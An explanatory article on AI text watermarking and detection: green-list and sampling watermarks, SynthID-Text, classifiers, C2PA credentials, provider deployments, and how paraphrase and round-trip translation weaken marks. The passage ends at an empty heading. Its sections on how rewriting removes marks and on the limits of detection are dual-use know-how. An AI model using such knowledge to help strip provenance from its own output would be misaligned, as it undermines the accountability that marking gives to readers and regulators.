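# Translation and paraphrase as ways to strip provenance from AI-generated text

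## How AI text is marked, detected and rewritten

Provenance is information about where a text came from, which for AI-generated text mainly means whether an AI model produced or processed the words. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required AI providers to mark the text their models write. Several providers do this with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that anyone with a secret key can test for. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, not in hidden characters or a label, it survives copying and pasting but weakens when someone changes the words.

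People often reword a clumsy paragraph or run a page through a translation program, usually without meaning to hide its origin. Whether the text's provenance can still be detected afterward depends on what the detector measures, which in turn depends on how a language model writes.

### How a model chooses its next word

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A fixed table called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models at about 100,000 tokens, including punctuation marks.

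A language model generates text one token at a time. It takes all the tokens so far, including the user's request, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by giving a token with logit l the probability exp(l) divided by the sum of exp(l) over the whole vocabulary. Software on the provider's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The "temperature" setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At any higher setting, the same request can produce a different text on each run.

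Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather that breaks off after "cold and". A model would almost never continue it with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both good candidates, and the reader will hardly care which one appears. The distribution has high entropy when several tokens have a fair chance, and low entropy when one token takes nearly all the probability. A long answer contains many choices that make little difference to the reader, and these choices carry the watermark.

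A provider can influence such a choice by adjusting the probabilities before the draw, or by leaving them unchanged and controlling the draw itself.

### The green-list watermark

A green-list watermark tilts the probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out the scheme that most later work starts from. For each new token it goes as follows:

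1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software feeds the preceding token and the secret key into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but comes out the same every time. That number seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, converts the logits to probabilities, and draws.

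Each drawn token becomes the preceding token for the next draw, which gives a new seed and a new split into green and red words. No word is therefore green in every context. "Grey" may be green after "and" but red after "very", and nobody can tell which it is without the key.

In the simplest version of the scheme, the software never picks a red token. This makes detection trivial, because with lists of equal size, an ordinary writer has a 1 in 2^T chance of avoiding the red list for T tokens in a row. But the rule damages the prose wherever only one word will do. The word after "Barack" should be "Obama", for example, but half the time "Obama" is red. Adding δ is gentler because it has a strong effect when the model has many good options and very little when it has only one. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the weight of each green token is multiplied by about 7.4. If the model is indifferent between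 all tokens, the chance of a green one rises from 25% to about 71%. If the model gives a single red token 99% of the probability, that token is still chosen at least 93% of the time.

The detector needs neither the model nor the user's request. It splits the suspect text into tokens, rebuilds the green list at each position from the key and the preceding token, and counts the tokens that fall on their green lists. Call the count G and the number of tokens T. The test statistic is

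z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens in excess of the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in text written without knowledge of the key. So z is the excess measured in standard deviations.

In an unmarked text of T = 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens is 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.12. If the detector finds G = 100 green tokens, then z = (100 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 8.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues declare a watermark when z exceeds 4, which happens for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In this example, 75 green tokens are enough to exceed that threshold, so the text can lose some of its 100 and still be detected.

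Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested how often the detector catches marked text. They used a small open model to generate about 500 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At those settings, a text reaches the detection threshold of z = 4 at about 128 green tokens. The marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, and the detector caught every text outside the quarter with the least entropy. The typical miss was a passage that the model had memorised from a human source and reproduced almost word for word, so it is not obvious that the detector was wrong.

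The test can overstate the evidence for a watermark because it treats each token's colour as independent, but the second word of a repeated pair gets the same colour every time. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human text that contains "Barack Obama" forty times collects forty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advise counting each repeated sequence only once.

### Sampling watermarks, from Aaronson to SynthID-Text

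The green list slightly distorts the model's output on every draw. A sampling watermark avoids this by leaving the probabilities unchanged and using a key and the preceding tokens, instead of a random draw, to choose each token.

Aaronson worked out the first such proposal at OpenAI in 2022. It uses a pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that look random to everyone except the holder of the key, who can compute them again. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post that the French AI company Mistral published in December 2026, explains this with coin tosses. A series of heads and tails generated from a secret seed passes every test of fairness, but whoever has the seed can regenerate the series and recognise it. A fair coin would match twelve given tosses only about once in 4,000 tries.

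A text watermark has to choose tokens using the model's probabilities as well as the key. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on its own watermark, gives the full rule. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to assign every candidate token a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

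Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key yields R = 0.5 for "grey" and 0.7 for "overcast". Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.32 and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so "overcast" wins. If both words had received 0.7, "grey" would have won with 0.55. Over all possible keys, "grey" wins exactly 60% of the time and "overcast" exactly 40%, matching the model's probabilities. Researchers call such a watermark distortion-free. It doesn't push the model towards worse words, which is a common complaint about watermarks, because a model without a watermark also chooses between "grey" and "overcast" at random.

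The chosen tokens, however, tend to have high R values. The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1−R), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. The detector again doesn't need the prompt, since R depends only on the key and on tokens in the text. The sum's distribution in unmarked text is known exactly, so the false positive rate, the share of unmarked or human-written texts that a test wrongly flags, is also known exactly.

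In Aaronson's scheme, if the key is fixed, the same request always produces the same answer, and a text that repeats a few words can fall into a loop. Sander and colleagues avoid this by switching at random between two keys, and Mistral does so by picking a hidden set of keys for each request. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which runs in Gemini and which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, uses a tournament to choose words instead.

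Raschka (2026), in slides on Claude's watermark, works through a small example. The model has four candidates for the next word: "grey" at 0.50, "overcast" at 0.30, "gloomy" at 0.15 and "cloudy" at 0.05. The key and the preceding tokens give each word a string of random bits, its g-values, with one bit for each round of the tournament. With three rounds, "grey" gets 1, 0, 1; "overcast" gets 0, 1, 0; "gloomy" gets 0, 0, 1; and "cloudy" gets 1, 0, 0.

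The method draws eight candidates at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. The first round pairs them up and keeps the word with the higher first bit in each pair, breaking ties at random. In Raschka's example, "cloudy" wins a tie-break against "grey", another "grey" beats "overcast", a second "overcast" wins a tie-break against "gloomy", and the last pair is "grey" against "grey". In the second round, which compares second bits, "cloudy" and "grey" tie at 0, while "overcast" beats the other "grey" by 1 to 0. If "grey" wins the tie-break against "cloudy", it then beats "overcast" on third bits in the final.

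A working system can compute the combined effect of these matches on the probabilities, round by round, instead of running each match. In the first round, the words with a 1 ("grey" and "cloudy") have a combined probability of 55%. A word with a 0 can win only against another 0, so the chance of "overcast" falls from 30% to 13.5%, while "grey" rises from 50% to 72.5%. A green list also makes some words more likely and others less likely, but here the gains and losses cancel exactly. Averaged over all possible bit assignments, every word keeps the probability the model gave it.

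To detect the mark, a program recomputes the bits for each token. About half of the bits are 1s in unmarked text, and more than half are in marked text. Early rounds provide more evidence than late ones because the entrants in the final round are often copies of one word, so the bits have little effect on the outcome. *TextSeal* and *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a paper on watermarks that carry longer messages, both give early rounds more weight for this reason. In the latter, the weights fall linearly from 10 for the first round to 1 for the last.

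Google DeepMind also proposed a SynthID-Text detector that uses a small model, trained on marked and unmarked text, to estimate the probability of a watermark. Sander and colleagues refuse to use it, mainly because a learned estimate comes with no guaranteed false positive rate, such as at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. In their tests, it also performed much worse on kinds of text it had not been trained on. Those measurements deserve some caution, because the researchers work at Meta, which has a rival watermark to promote, and they concede that they could not reproduce the detector's published results. The lack of a guarantee does not depend on the measurements, and it matters a great deal to anyone who means to accuse a student or a journalist of using AI.

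Green-list and sampling watermarks both depend on exact sequences of tokens, so rewording can disrupt them. Rewording disturbs a semantic watermark less because its pattern is tied to the meaning of the text. Semantic watermarks need an additional model to represent that meaning numerically, and Sander and colleagues leave them out of their comparison because this makes them harder to deploy.

### Why some texts carry little signal

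No watermark can leave a signal in a token if the model had no alternative to it. In Aaronson's scheme, the signal shrinks quickly as the number of likely tokens falls. A token chosen from four equally likely options has an expected score of about 2.1, and one chosen from two has an expected score of 1.5. If only one token was possible, the expected score is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

If a marked model writes 200 tokens, each a free choice between two options, the expected total is 300. Unmarked text of the same length has an expected total of 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the gap is seven standard deviations and a detector would easily catch it. If only 20 of the 200 tokens involve such a choice and the rest are forced, the marked model's expected total is 210, which is well within the range of chance.

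Anthropic identifies several kinds of text in which a watermark is harder to detect. Only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice. Dense factual prose contains many such spots. Proofreading leaves even less room for a watermark, because when a user asks only for grammar and punctuation corrections, nearly all the words remain the user's own and only the few corrections can carry the mark. Short passages are also difficult because they contain few tokens to count.

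Anthropic expects code to carry a weaker watermark than most writing, because a wrong term breaks a program. But Aaronson, in the comments on his post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of many operations. Both can be right, since a long program offers many free choices in total even if each line offers few, and a detector adds up the signal over the whole text.

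In its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. A person may have come up with every idea in it and used Claude to translate or summarise. The absence of a mark doesn't show whether AI wrote the text, since it may come from another company's model, or from Claude before the marking began.

### Classifiers, content credentials and provider logs

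A classifier judges from style and statistics whether a text is AI-generated, without needing a key or a mark. Its makers train it on large samples of human and machine writing to learn which habits distinguish them. Anthropic mentions two habits that give AI text away: frequent sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y", and the word "quietly". A commercial classifier such as Pangram weighs a great many such features, most of them too faint for a reader to notice. Since it doesn't need anyone's cooperation, it can flag text from companies that don't mark their output and from models that people run on their own computers. For now, Aaronson sends colleagues who suspect their students of using AI to Pangram as a first step. But nobody can derive a classifier's false positive rate mathematically. Its makers have to measure it on samples of human writing, and the figure holds only for writing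 that resembles those samples.

A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin, which software attaches to the file under an open standard called C2PA that camera makers and photo editors also use. When Claude produces an image file, for instance, the file's metadata carries a signed note that Claude made or processed it. A checking program reads the note and verifies the signature, which nobody can forge without the signer's private key. The check does not depend on the content's wording or style. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, calls such signed metadata fully reliable in this sense but notes that only richer file formats can hold it and that it is easy to remove. A paragraph that someone copies from a chat window into an email loses any file metadata.

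A provider log is a provider's stored record of its model's outputs. To check a suspect text, the provider searches the record for a match to the text or a condensed form of it. Aaronson raised the idea in 2022 as the obvious alternative to a watermark, since OpenAI runs the server and could keep everything. He thought it might be necessary in serious cases, such as those involving the police, but he noted that it is hard to answer questions about a stored text without revealing something about how other people use the system, and that a match can be meaningless. For example, every competent source gives the same text when asked for the first hundred prime numbers, so finding that text in the log does not show that the suspect copy came from the model.

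### Paraphrasing, translation and the round trip

Paraphrasing rewords a text in the same language while keeping its meaning. One-way translation puts the text into another language, and round-trip translation translates it into another language and back. A person can do any of these by hand, and programs do them in seconds.

Translation and paraphrase disturb different things, as a simple example helps to show. If a model wrote "The weather today was cold and grey" with a watermark that uses one preceding token, and each word counts as one token, the mark depends on six pairs of neighbouring words, starting with "the weather" and "weather today".

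A paraphrase might read "It was a grey, chilly day". This keeps the language, the meaning and two of the words, "was" and "grey", but both words have new neighbours and none of the six word pairs is left. Paraphrasing changes vocabulary, word order and often the boundaries between sentences. The extent varies enormously, from a few synonyms to a fresh text, but names, figures and technical terms tend to stay regardless.

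A German translation reads "Das Wetter war heute kalt und grau". Every token is new, though a longer text might keep a few names or numbers. The translation preserves the content, the order of the points, and roughly the division into sentences and paragraphs. A detector with the original watermark key still returns a score for the German text, but the score is almost unrelated to the key because the human or machine translator chose the words without it.

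Translating the sentence back into English might give "The weather was cold and grey today", which has the same seven words as the original, with only "today" moved. Four of the six pairs of adjacent words survive: "the weather", "was cold", "cold and" and "and grey". A round trip can therefore preserve more of the wording than a free paraphrase does. In a longer, more complex sentence, the second translation would also introduce different synonyms and constructions, so some of the style would come from the translation program.

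The number of preceding tokens also matters. If the watermark in this example used three preceding tokens rather than one, the original sentence would contain four sequences of four words, and only "was cold and grey" would remain after the round trip. A longer window makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out and less prone to repetition, but each altered word then removes more of the surrounding evidence.

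Classifiers rely on style, and a rewrite may replace one machine style with another. A search of logged outputs depends on how close the rewrite stays to the stored text. A credential depends on whether the file and its metadata are preserved, regardless of the wording.

Translation can also add a mark. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries Claude's watermark even if a person wrote the original. If a model wrote the original, the translated page may carry the translating model's mark instead of the first model's.

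### Measuring how well detection works

Every detector described so far, except the credential check, produces a score, which may be a z value, a sum, a probability or a degree of similarity. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the text counts as marked or AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also accuses more innocent authors. Two figures describe the result: the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of marked or AI-generated texts that the test catches. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

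Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUC, which is the probability that the test scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient because it requires no threshold, but it can mislead because it summarizes performance over all thresholds, including those that would wrongly flag a third or half of all human authors. Nobody would use a detector at such a setting, yet good results there raise the AUC as much as good results at usable settings.

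A calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked texts both follow the familiar bell curve, with the same spread, and the curve for marked texts lies further to the right. The AUC then fixes the distance between the curves, and with it the detection rate at any false positive rate:

| AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | at 0.1% | at 0.003% (z above 4) |
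|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 24% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 can still miss nine marked texts in ten at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Loosening the threshold to allow a false positive rate of 1% raises the detection rate to 30%, but it also flags more unmarked texts. If a university used this looser threshold to check 10,000 essays that students wrote unaided and 1,000 that they did not, the detector would flag about 100 of the first group and 300 of the second, so one accusation in four would be false.

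Real scores need not follow bell curves, and the AUC does not show their shape. A detector could clearly separate 80% of marked texts from unmarked ones but score the other 20% as if they were unmarked. Its AUC would also be 0.90, but it would detect 80% of marked texts at a 0.1% false positive rate, eight times as many as the detector in the table. This mixture is plausible for rewritten text, because rewriting leaves some passages almost untouched and changes others more.

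Evaluations aimed at real use first fix the false positive rate, then report the detection rate at that point. In its December 2026 post, Mistral reports that at a target of 0.1% false positives, its detector catches 91–95% of marked answers 256 tokens long, roughly a long paragraph. Those answers had not been reworded or translated.

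## The case for marking text although rewriting weakens the mark

Supporters of watermarking think that much of the AI text people read is almost unedited, like the answers in Mistral's test, which came straight from the model. Someone asks a chatbot for a product description or a reply to a complaint, changes a word or two, and pastes the result where it is needed, with the watermark still in it. Supporters think the watermark is worth having even if a determined person can remove it, because few people will try.

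The companies that mark text concede that rewriting weakens the mark, so the disagreement is about how much this matters. Anthropic lists heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation among the reasons why text from Claude may carry no detectable mark. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, an article from a Japanese consultancy, that Google's developer documentation acknowledges the same weakness in SynthID-Text and adds that Google did not design it to directly stop motivated adversaries.

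### Ordinary editing and the effort of removal

Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. The 200-token green-list example from the previous section had 50 more green tokens than chance would give, for a z of 8.2 against a threshold of 4. Suppose an editor changes one word in ten, scattered through the text, and each word is one token. A token still carries the watermark only if it and the token before it are both unchanged, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The excess shrinks to about 40, and z falls to 6.6. If the editor changes three words in ten, about half the excess is left and z is right at the threshold. A text four times as long would still score 8 with the same share of words changed, because the excess grows in proportion to the length and the standard deviation only with its square root.

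That example starts with a strong mark, but a deployed one can be much more fragile. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector for its own watermark caught only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words had changed.

Removing the mark also takes some work. Raschka points out that nobody without the key knows which words carry it, so anyone who wants it gone has to change many words and may make the text worse. Hamamoto calls the watermark a speed bump and cites *Mark My Words*, a 2025 evaluation of watermarks by Piet and colleagues, for the view that a student trying to skip homework is unlikely to put an essay through several rounds of rewriting. That is an untested guess, and it looks weaker now that a program can do the rewriting in seconds, although a student still has to think of using one and care enough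 to do it.

Anthropic also says that once every word has been changed, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This argument is persuasive when a person has rewritten a draft from scratch, but not when another program did the rewriting, because an AI then chose every word of the new version too.

Supporters can add that marking has little effect on user ratings or generation speed. Hamamoto reports that Google compared marked and unmarked answers across about 20 million live Gemini responses and found that the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and that marked answers took 0.57% longer to generate. If those figures hold elsewhere, even a modest benefit could justify marking, provided people do not misuse the detection results.

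### What a found mark means

The best argument for marking text is that a positive result can still be informative even when rewriting has made most marked texts undetectable. Rewriting lowers the detection rate but hardly affects the false positive rate, because words chosen without the key match it only by chance.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 texts came from a model that marks its output, and people have reworded so many of those 1,000 that the detector catches only 20% of them, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 200 texts from the model and 9 others, so about 96% of its flags are correct. Of the 9,791 texts it does not flag, 800 came from the model, so a negative result lowers the chance that a text came from the model only from 10% to about 8%.

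The argument depends heavily on a low false positive rate. At 1%, the target rate for OpenAI's published figures, the same detector would wrongly flag 90 texts along with the 200 it flagged correctly, so nearly a third of its findings would be wrong. The argument also assumes that nobody has forged the mark. Hamamoto describes research in which outsiders learned enough about a watermark's secret rule to imitate the watermark, which would let them blame a company for an offensive text that its model didn't produce.

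A genuine mark shows that the model processed the text, but Anthropic says it cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". OpenAI similarly warns that its own mark does not verify that a text is accurate, settle who owns it or measure how much a person contributed, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Neither company's mark identifies the user.

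Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own releases just by having Claude clean up, format or translate them. The risk is small for light proofreading, where Claude chooses few of the words, and greatest for translation, where it chooses all of them.

### What a missing mark does not mean

A missing mark has many innocent explanations besides human authorship. The passage may be short or come from another company's model, or someone may have mixed it into other writing. Much AI text was never marked, and Hamamoto notes that there is no practical way to force a watermark onto a model that people download and run themselves.

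Some detection tools allow for this. Google's published detector for SynthID-Text can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" and "not watermarked". OpenAI runs a public checker for images and audio. When it finds no signal in an image, it draws no firm conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Such caution is even more appropriate for text, which people alter more freely.

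### What providers have deployed

Three large providers have added text watermarks to products or begun to, and none lets the general public test for its mark.

| Provider | Text that carries the mark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google (SynthID-Text) | Gemini's text, since 2024 | Google, which holds the keys for Gemini; the method's code is public |
| Anthropic (a version of SynthID-Text) | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected business customers, in a private preview |
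| OpenAI (textGrain) | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; elsewhere only if API customers switch it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |

Google's public code is not enough to check whether Gemini wrote a particular paragraph, because the detector needs the key that Gemini used. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, found in late November that labs were tightly controlling both detectors and keys.

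Anthropic's coverage is the broadest. It lists 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the mark is also present when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, the mark is unreliable in some configurations. Organisations that can apply to use the detector include regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups in the EU. Anthropic plans to widen access.

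The company marks text globally, saying it has no durable way to limit marking by region. Raschka found this puzzling, since a provider applies the watermark during generation, without retraining the model. OpenAI has since chosen a regional default for its own apps.

OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 and said the European rollout would take some weeks. A month later, Hamamoto could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. The mark is off by default in the API, but customers anywhere can turn it on for selected models. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without revealing prompts or conversations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, notes that a newsroom could qualify for access to the detector, but an ordinary user cannot paste a text into a public tool. OpenAI says it restricts access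 because the detector may miss watermarks or produce false positives. It plans to release the technology as open source.

Mistral published its Keyrings watermark and TextOrca detector on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's transition period for older systems ended. The summary of that post describes a method and test results, but doesn't mention any product that carries the mark or any group that may use the detector. In Mistral's tests, Keyrings outperformed SynthID-Text and textGrain. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison. When every company's tests favour its own watermark, outside researchers need access to the detectors before anyone can rank the watermarks.

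### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a text watermark well before it deployed one. It disclosed this in May 2024 and explained in an August update why it had not released it. Hamamoto reports that the mark survived local rewording, but that translation or a rewrite by another model could defeat it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It gave priority to images and audio, where it saw a greater risk of deception. Cloud Wars quotes the company describing the text watermark as something "we continue to consider as we research alternatives".

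OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. In *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector*, van der Watt describes two surveys. In a global survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In an internal survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said such a tool would put them off. A company that marked its text while its competitors did not could expect to lose some of those users.

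By October 2026 the law required marking, and OpenAI presented textGrain as its response. The company did not claim to have solved the problems it had described in 2024. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and OpenAI still says it treats text differently from images because text is easy to rewrite and translate. The legal position had changed since 2024, and the competitive position had probably changed with it, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the same EU code of practice.

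The worry about stigma also remains. Most people in the EU are not native English speakers, so marking text by default in Europe puts the mark on the writing of the people OpenAI was concerned about. Restricting access to the detector reduces this problem while the restriction lasts, because teachers and employers cannot hold the mark against anyone if they have no way to test for it.

OpenAI's reversal is weak evidence that marking works, because a company acting under a legal duty may still have its earlier doubts. Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, about two years before the European duty applied, so its decision is stronger evidence.

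### Whether most text travels unrewritten

The case for marking depends on most AI text reaching its readers without much rewriting. Little direct evidence supports this. Laboratory tests measure how a given amount of editing affects a mark, but they cannot show how much editing people do. A provider that stores its outputs could find out by sampling answers that users later published and checking how many still test positive.

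People often rewrite text without trying to remove its watermark, a possibility that the argument from ordinary use also tends to leave out. The mark survives only if they leave most of the words alone. For example, a Finnish shop owner might ask for a product description in English and then run it through a translation program. The owner has no interest in hiding anything, but the translation still removes the original watermark.

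How often people rewrite AI-generated text probably depends on what they stand to lose if it is detected. Someone who posts an AI-written restaurant review has little reason to disguise it, while a student who could fail a course has plenty. Watermarks may therefore work well for estimating how much of a website's content came from a chatbot, but badly for identifying AI text in the individual cases that people most want to settle. Hamamoto's examples of useful applications lean towards the first use: platforms filtering text in bulk, and providers finding their own outputs later.

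### Whether readers draw the wrong conclusion

The other condition is that readers do not take a missing mark as proof of human writing. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against this, but a warning on a help page doesn't show how people behave. The surveys from 2024 show that the public wants a detection tool, but not whether people would understand its results. Demand for quick verdicts is growing. Substack has built Pangram's classifier into its platform, and LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, according to Axios.

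For now, the providers mostly avoid the problem by restricting access to their detectors. Fact-checkers who have applied for access have presumably read the warnings. General readers can't misread results they never see, but they also don't benefit directly from the mark. If Anthropic opens its detector more widely, as it plans to, many more people will see negative results, some of them for chatbot text that someone has translated or reworded. Hamamoto advises companies never to let a detector alone decide a hiring, academic or legal matter, and to keep their own records of which model they used, when, and with which prompt.

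## The case that rewriting defeats any mark

The case for marking assumes that people leave most AI text roughly as it came, but the case against it starts from mathematics and needs no such assumption. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) shows that no detector can tell AI text from human text once the two are similar enough. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, a patient person can remove any watermark without making the text worse. Both proofs are sound, so the dispute is over how often their conditions hold.

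### How far apart two kinds of writing are

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two sources of text differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) pictures two lotteries over all possible texts, one for human writing and one for AI writing. Each text has some chance of coming up in each lottery, and the TV is half the sum of the differences between those two chances across all texts. The TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text can come up in both.

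Suppose there are only three ways to answer a complaint. People write a formal reply 40% of the time, a friendly one 40% and a curt one 20%, while a model writes them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time. The differences are 20, 5 and 15 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.2. This is the largest gap any test can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. The best test is flagging every formal reply, which catches 60% of the model's replies and wrongly flags 40% of the human ones.

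Sadasivan and colleagues turn this into a limit on the AUC. The detection rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus the TV, and it can't exceed 100% either. Averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best detector for the three replies scores 0.625.

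The limit is more severe at false positive rates that anyone would use. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 20.1% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, meaning the two kinds of writing hardly overlap.

### Whether AI text is growing more human

The limit matters only if the TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and support this with two experiments. They first trained small neural networks on an artificial language so simple that they could calculate the TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to that language. They then compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so they sorted the tokens into five groups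 and compared sequences of groups. The TV again fell as the models grew.

This is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Sorting tokens into five groups hides most of what distinguishes two texts, and it can only lower the measured TV. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 only to continue web text. Companies train chatbots further to answer in a particular style, which leaves patterns that readers and classifiers can notice. A more capable chatbot could well be further from ordinary human prose than GPT-2 was.

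Human writing also doesn't follow a single probability distribution. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language have different habits. A model's output also changes with its instructions. Its text may be easy to tell from most people's writing but very hard to tell from some people's, and those people would be the ones falsely accused.

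### What more text can do

If the TV between human and AI text is 0.1, a detector judging a single text has an AUC of at most about 0.6. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between a human collection and an AI collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, however small the difference in a single post. The number of posts needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the single-post value, so halving that value quadruples the number needed.

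As a rough example, if scores follow bell curves of equal spread and the total variation distance (TV) for one post is 0.1, one post would give an AUC of about 0.57. A hundred posts would give an AUC of 0.96 and a detection rate of 57% at a false positive rate of 1%. Four hundred posts would give a detection rate of 97% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing reduced another classifier's performance by about 15%, but that classifier still did better on longer passages.

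Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are hard to get. Sentences in one essay depend on each other, a teacher can't ask a student for a hundred essays, and an account may mix human posts with AI ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sentences, but it then needs more of them. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, because one concerns what happens as the sources grow alike and the other concerns how much extra evidence helps while they still differ. He adds that a longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but need not reduce its errors to zero. Extra pages of standard contract clauses, for example, don't help the detector if a lawyer and a model would both copy them. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply is therefore convincing for accounts and websites, but much less so for a single homework essay.

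### Why a watermark partly escapes the limit

With a watermark, the provider separates marked text from human text by tying word choices to a key, so detection no longer depends on the model's style. Hardly any human text would reach the 100 green tokens of the earlier 200-token example by chance, so the TV is close to 1 for anyone with the key. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the formula allows nearly perfect detection in this case.

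In a related exchange, Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that all language models choose words with pseudorandom numbers, so even unmarked AI text differs enormously from human text and the limit means nothing. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no practical program can find this difference without the seed behind the numbers, and that anyone trying to avoid detection could change the seed. That is a good answer for classifiers, but it doesn't apply to a watermark on a provider's own server, where the provider controls the numbers and its detector has the key.

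Sadasivan and colleagues extend the argument to watermarks by considering paraphrased text. They compare two groups of texts that share the meaning of a watermarked text, one written by a paraphrasing program and the other by people. For any watermark, the share of the program's rewrites that test positive is at most the share of the human versions that test positive, plus the total variation distance (TV) between the groups. If the TV is 0.05 and the detector flags 0.1% of the human versions, it can catch at most 5.1% of the rewrites. To raise that limit at the same TV, the provider would have to flag more of the human versions.

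The inequality is correct, but the TV can be large even when the program's prose sounds human. If the program leaves a few runs of the original words in place, the detector may still work, because people who never saw the original would rarely write those same runs. The TV might be small if the comparison were with people rewording the marked text by hand, since they would leave some runs in place too. But flagging their versions would not be an ordinary false alarm, because a model wrote the original. The argument therefore shows that a thorough enough rewrite defeats the mark, but not that the usual paraphrase is that thorough.

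### The impossibility theorem

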